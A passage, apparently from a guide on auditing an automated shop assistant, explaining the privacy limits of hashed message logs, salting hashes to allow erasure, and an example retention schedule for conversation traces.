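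- **Matching:** The same text always has the same hash. Someone who obtains a customer's message elsewhere can confirm that it was in the log, and two records with the same hash may belong to the same customer.
- **Linking:** The record usually has other fields, such as an order number, and the shop may still have the original text under the same ID.

Adding a long random value to each text before hashing it prevents guessing and matching, as long as the value stays secret. If a customer asks the shop to erase a message, the shop can delete both the message and its random value. The remaining hash then reveals nothing about the text, and the hash chain stays intact. The shop would have to deal with the order number separately.

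### A possible schedule for the shop

The shop could combine these considerations in a schedule like the one below. The periods are only examples, and the actual ones would depend on local law and how late its customers tend to complain.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces of conversations without a refund or refusal | 60 days | Most complaints arrive by then |
| Full traces of refunds and refusals | Until the deadline for legal claims | The shop may have to justify the decision |
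| Disputed runs, with any attribution tests | Until the dispute is over | A deleted record can't support either side |
| Steps, amounts and policy versions, without messages or customer details | Two years | The shop can look for repeated errors |
| Passwords and card numbers | Never store | An audit doesn't need them |

The software should delete records automatically when their retention period ends, unless someone has complained about the run they describe. The shop can test this by filing a complaint about a made-up order on day 59 and checking on day 61 that the trace still exists.
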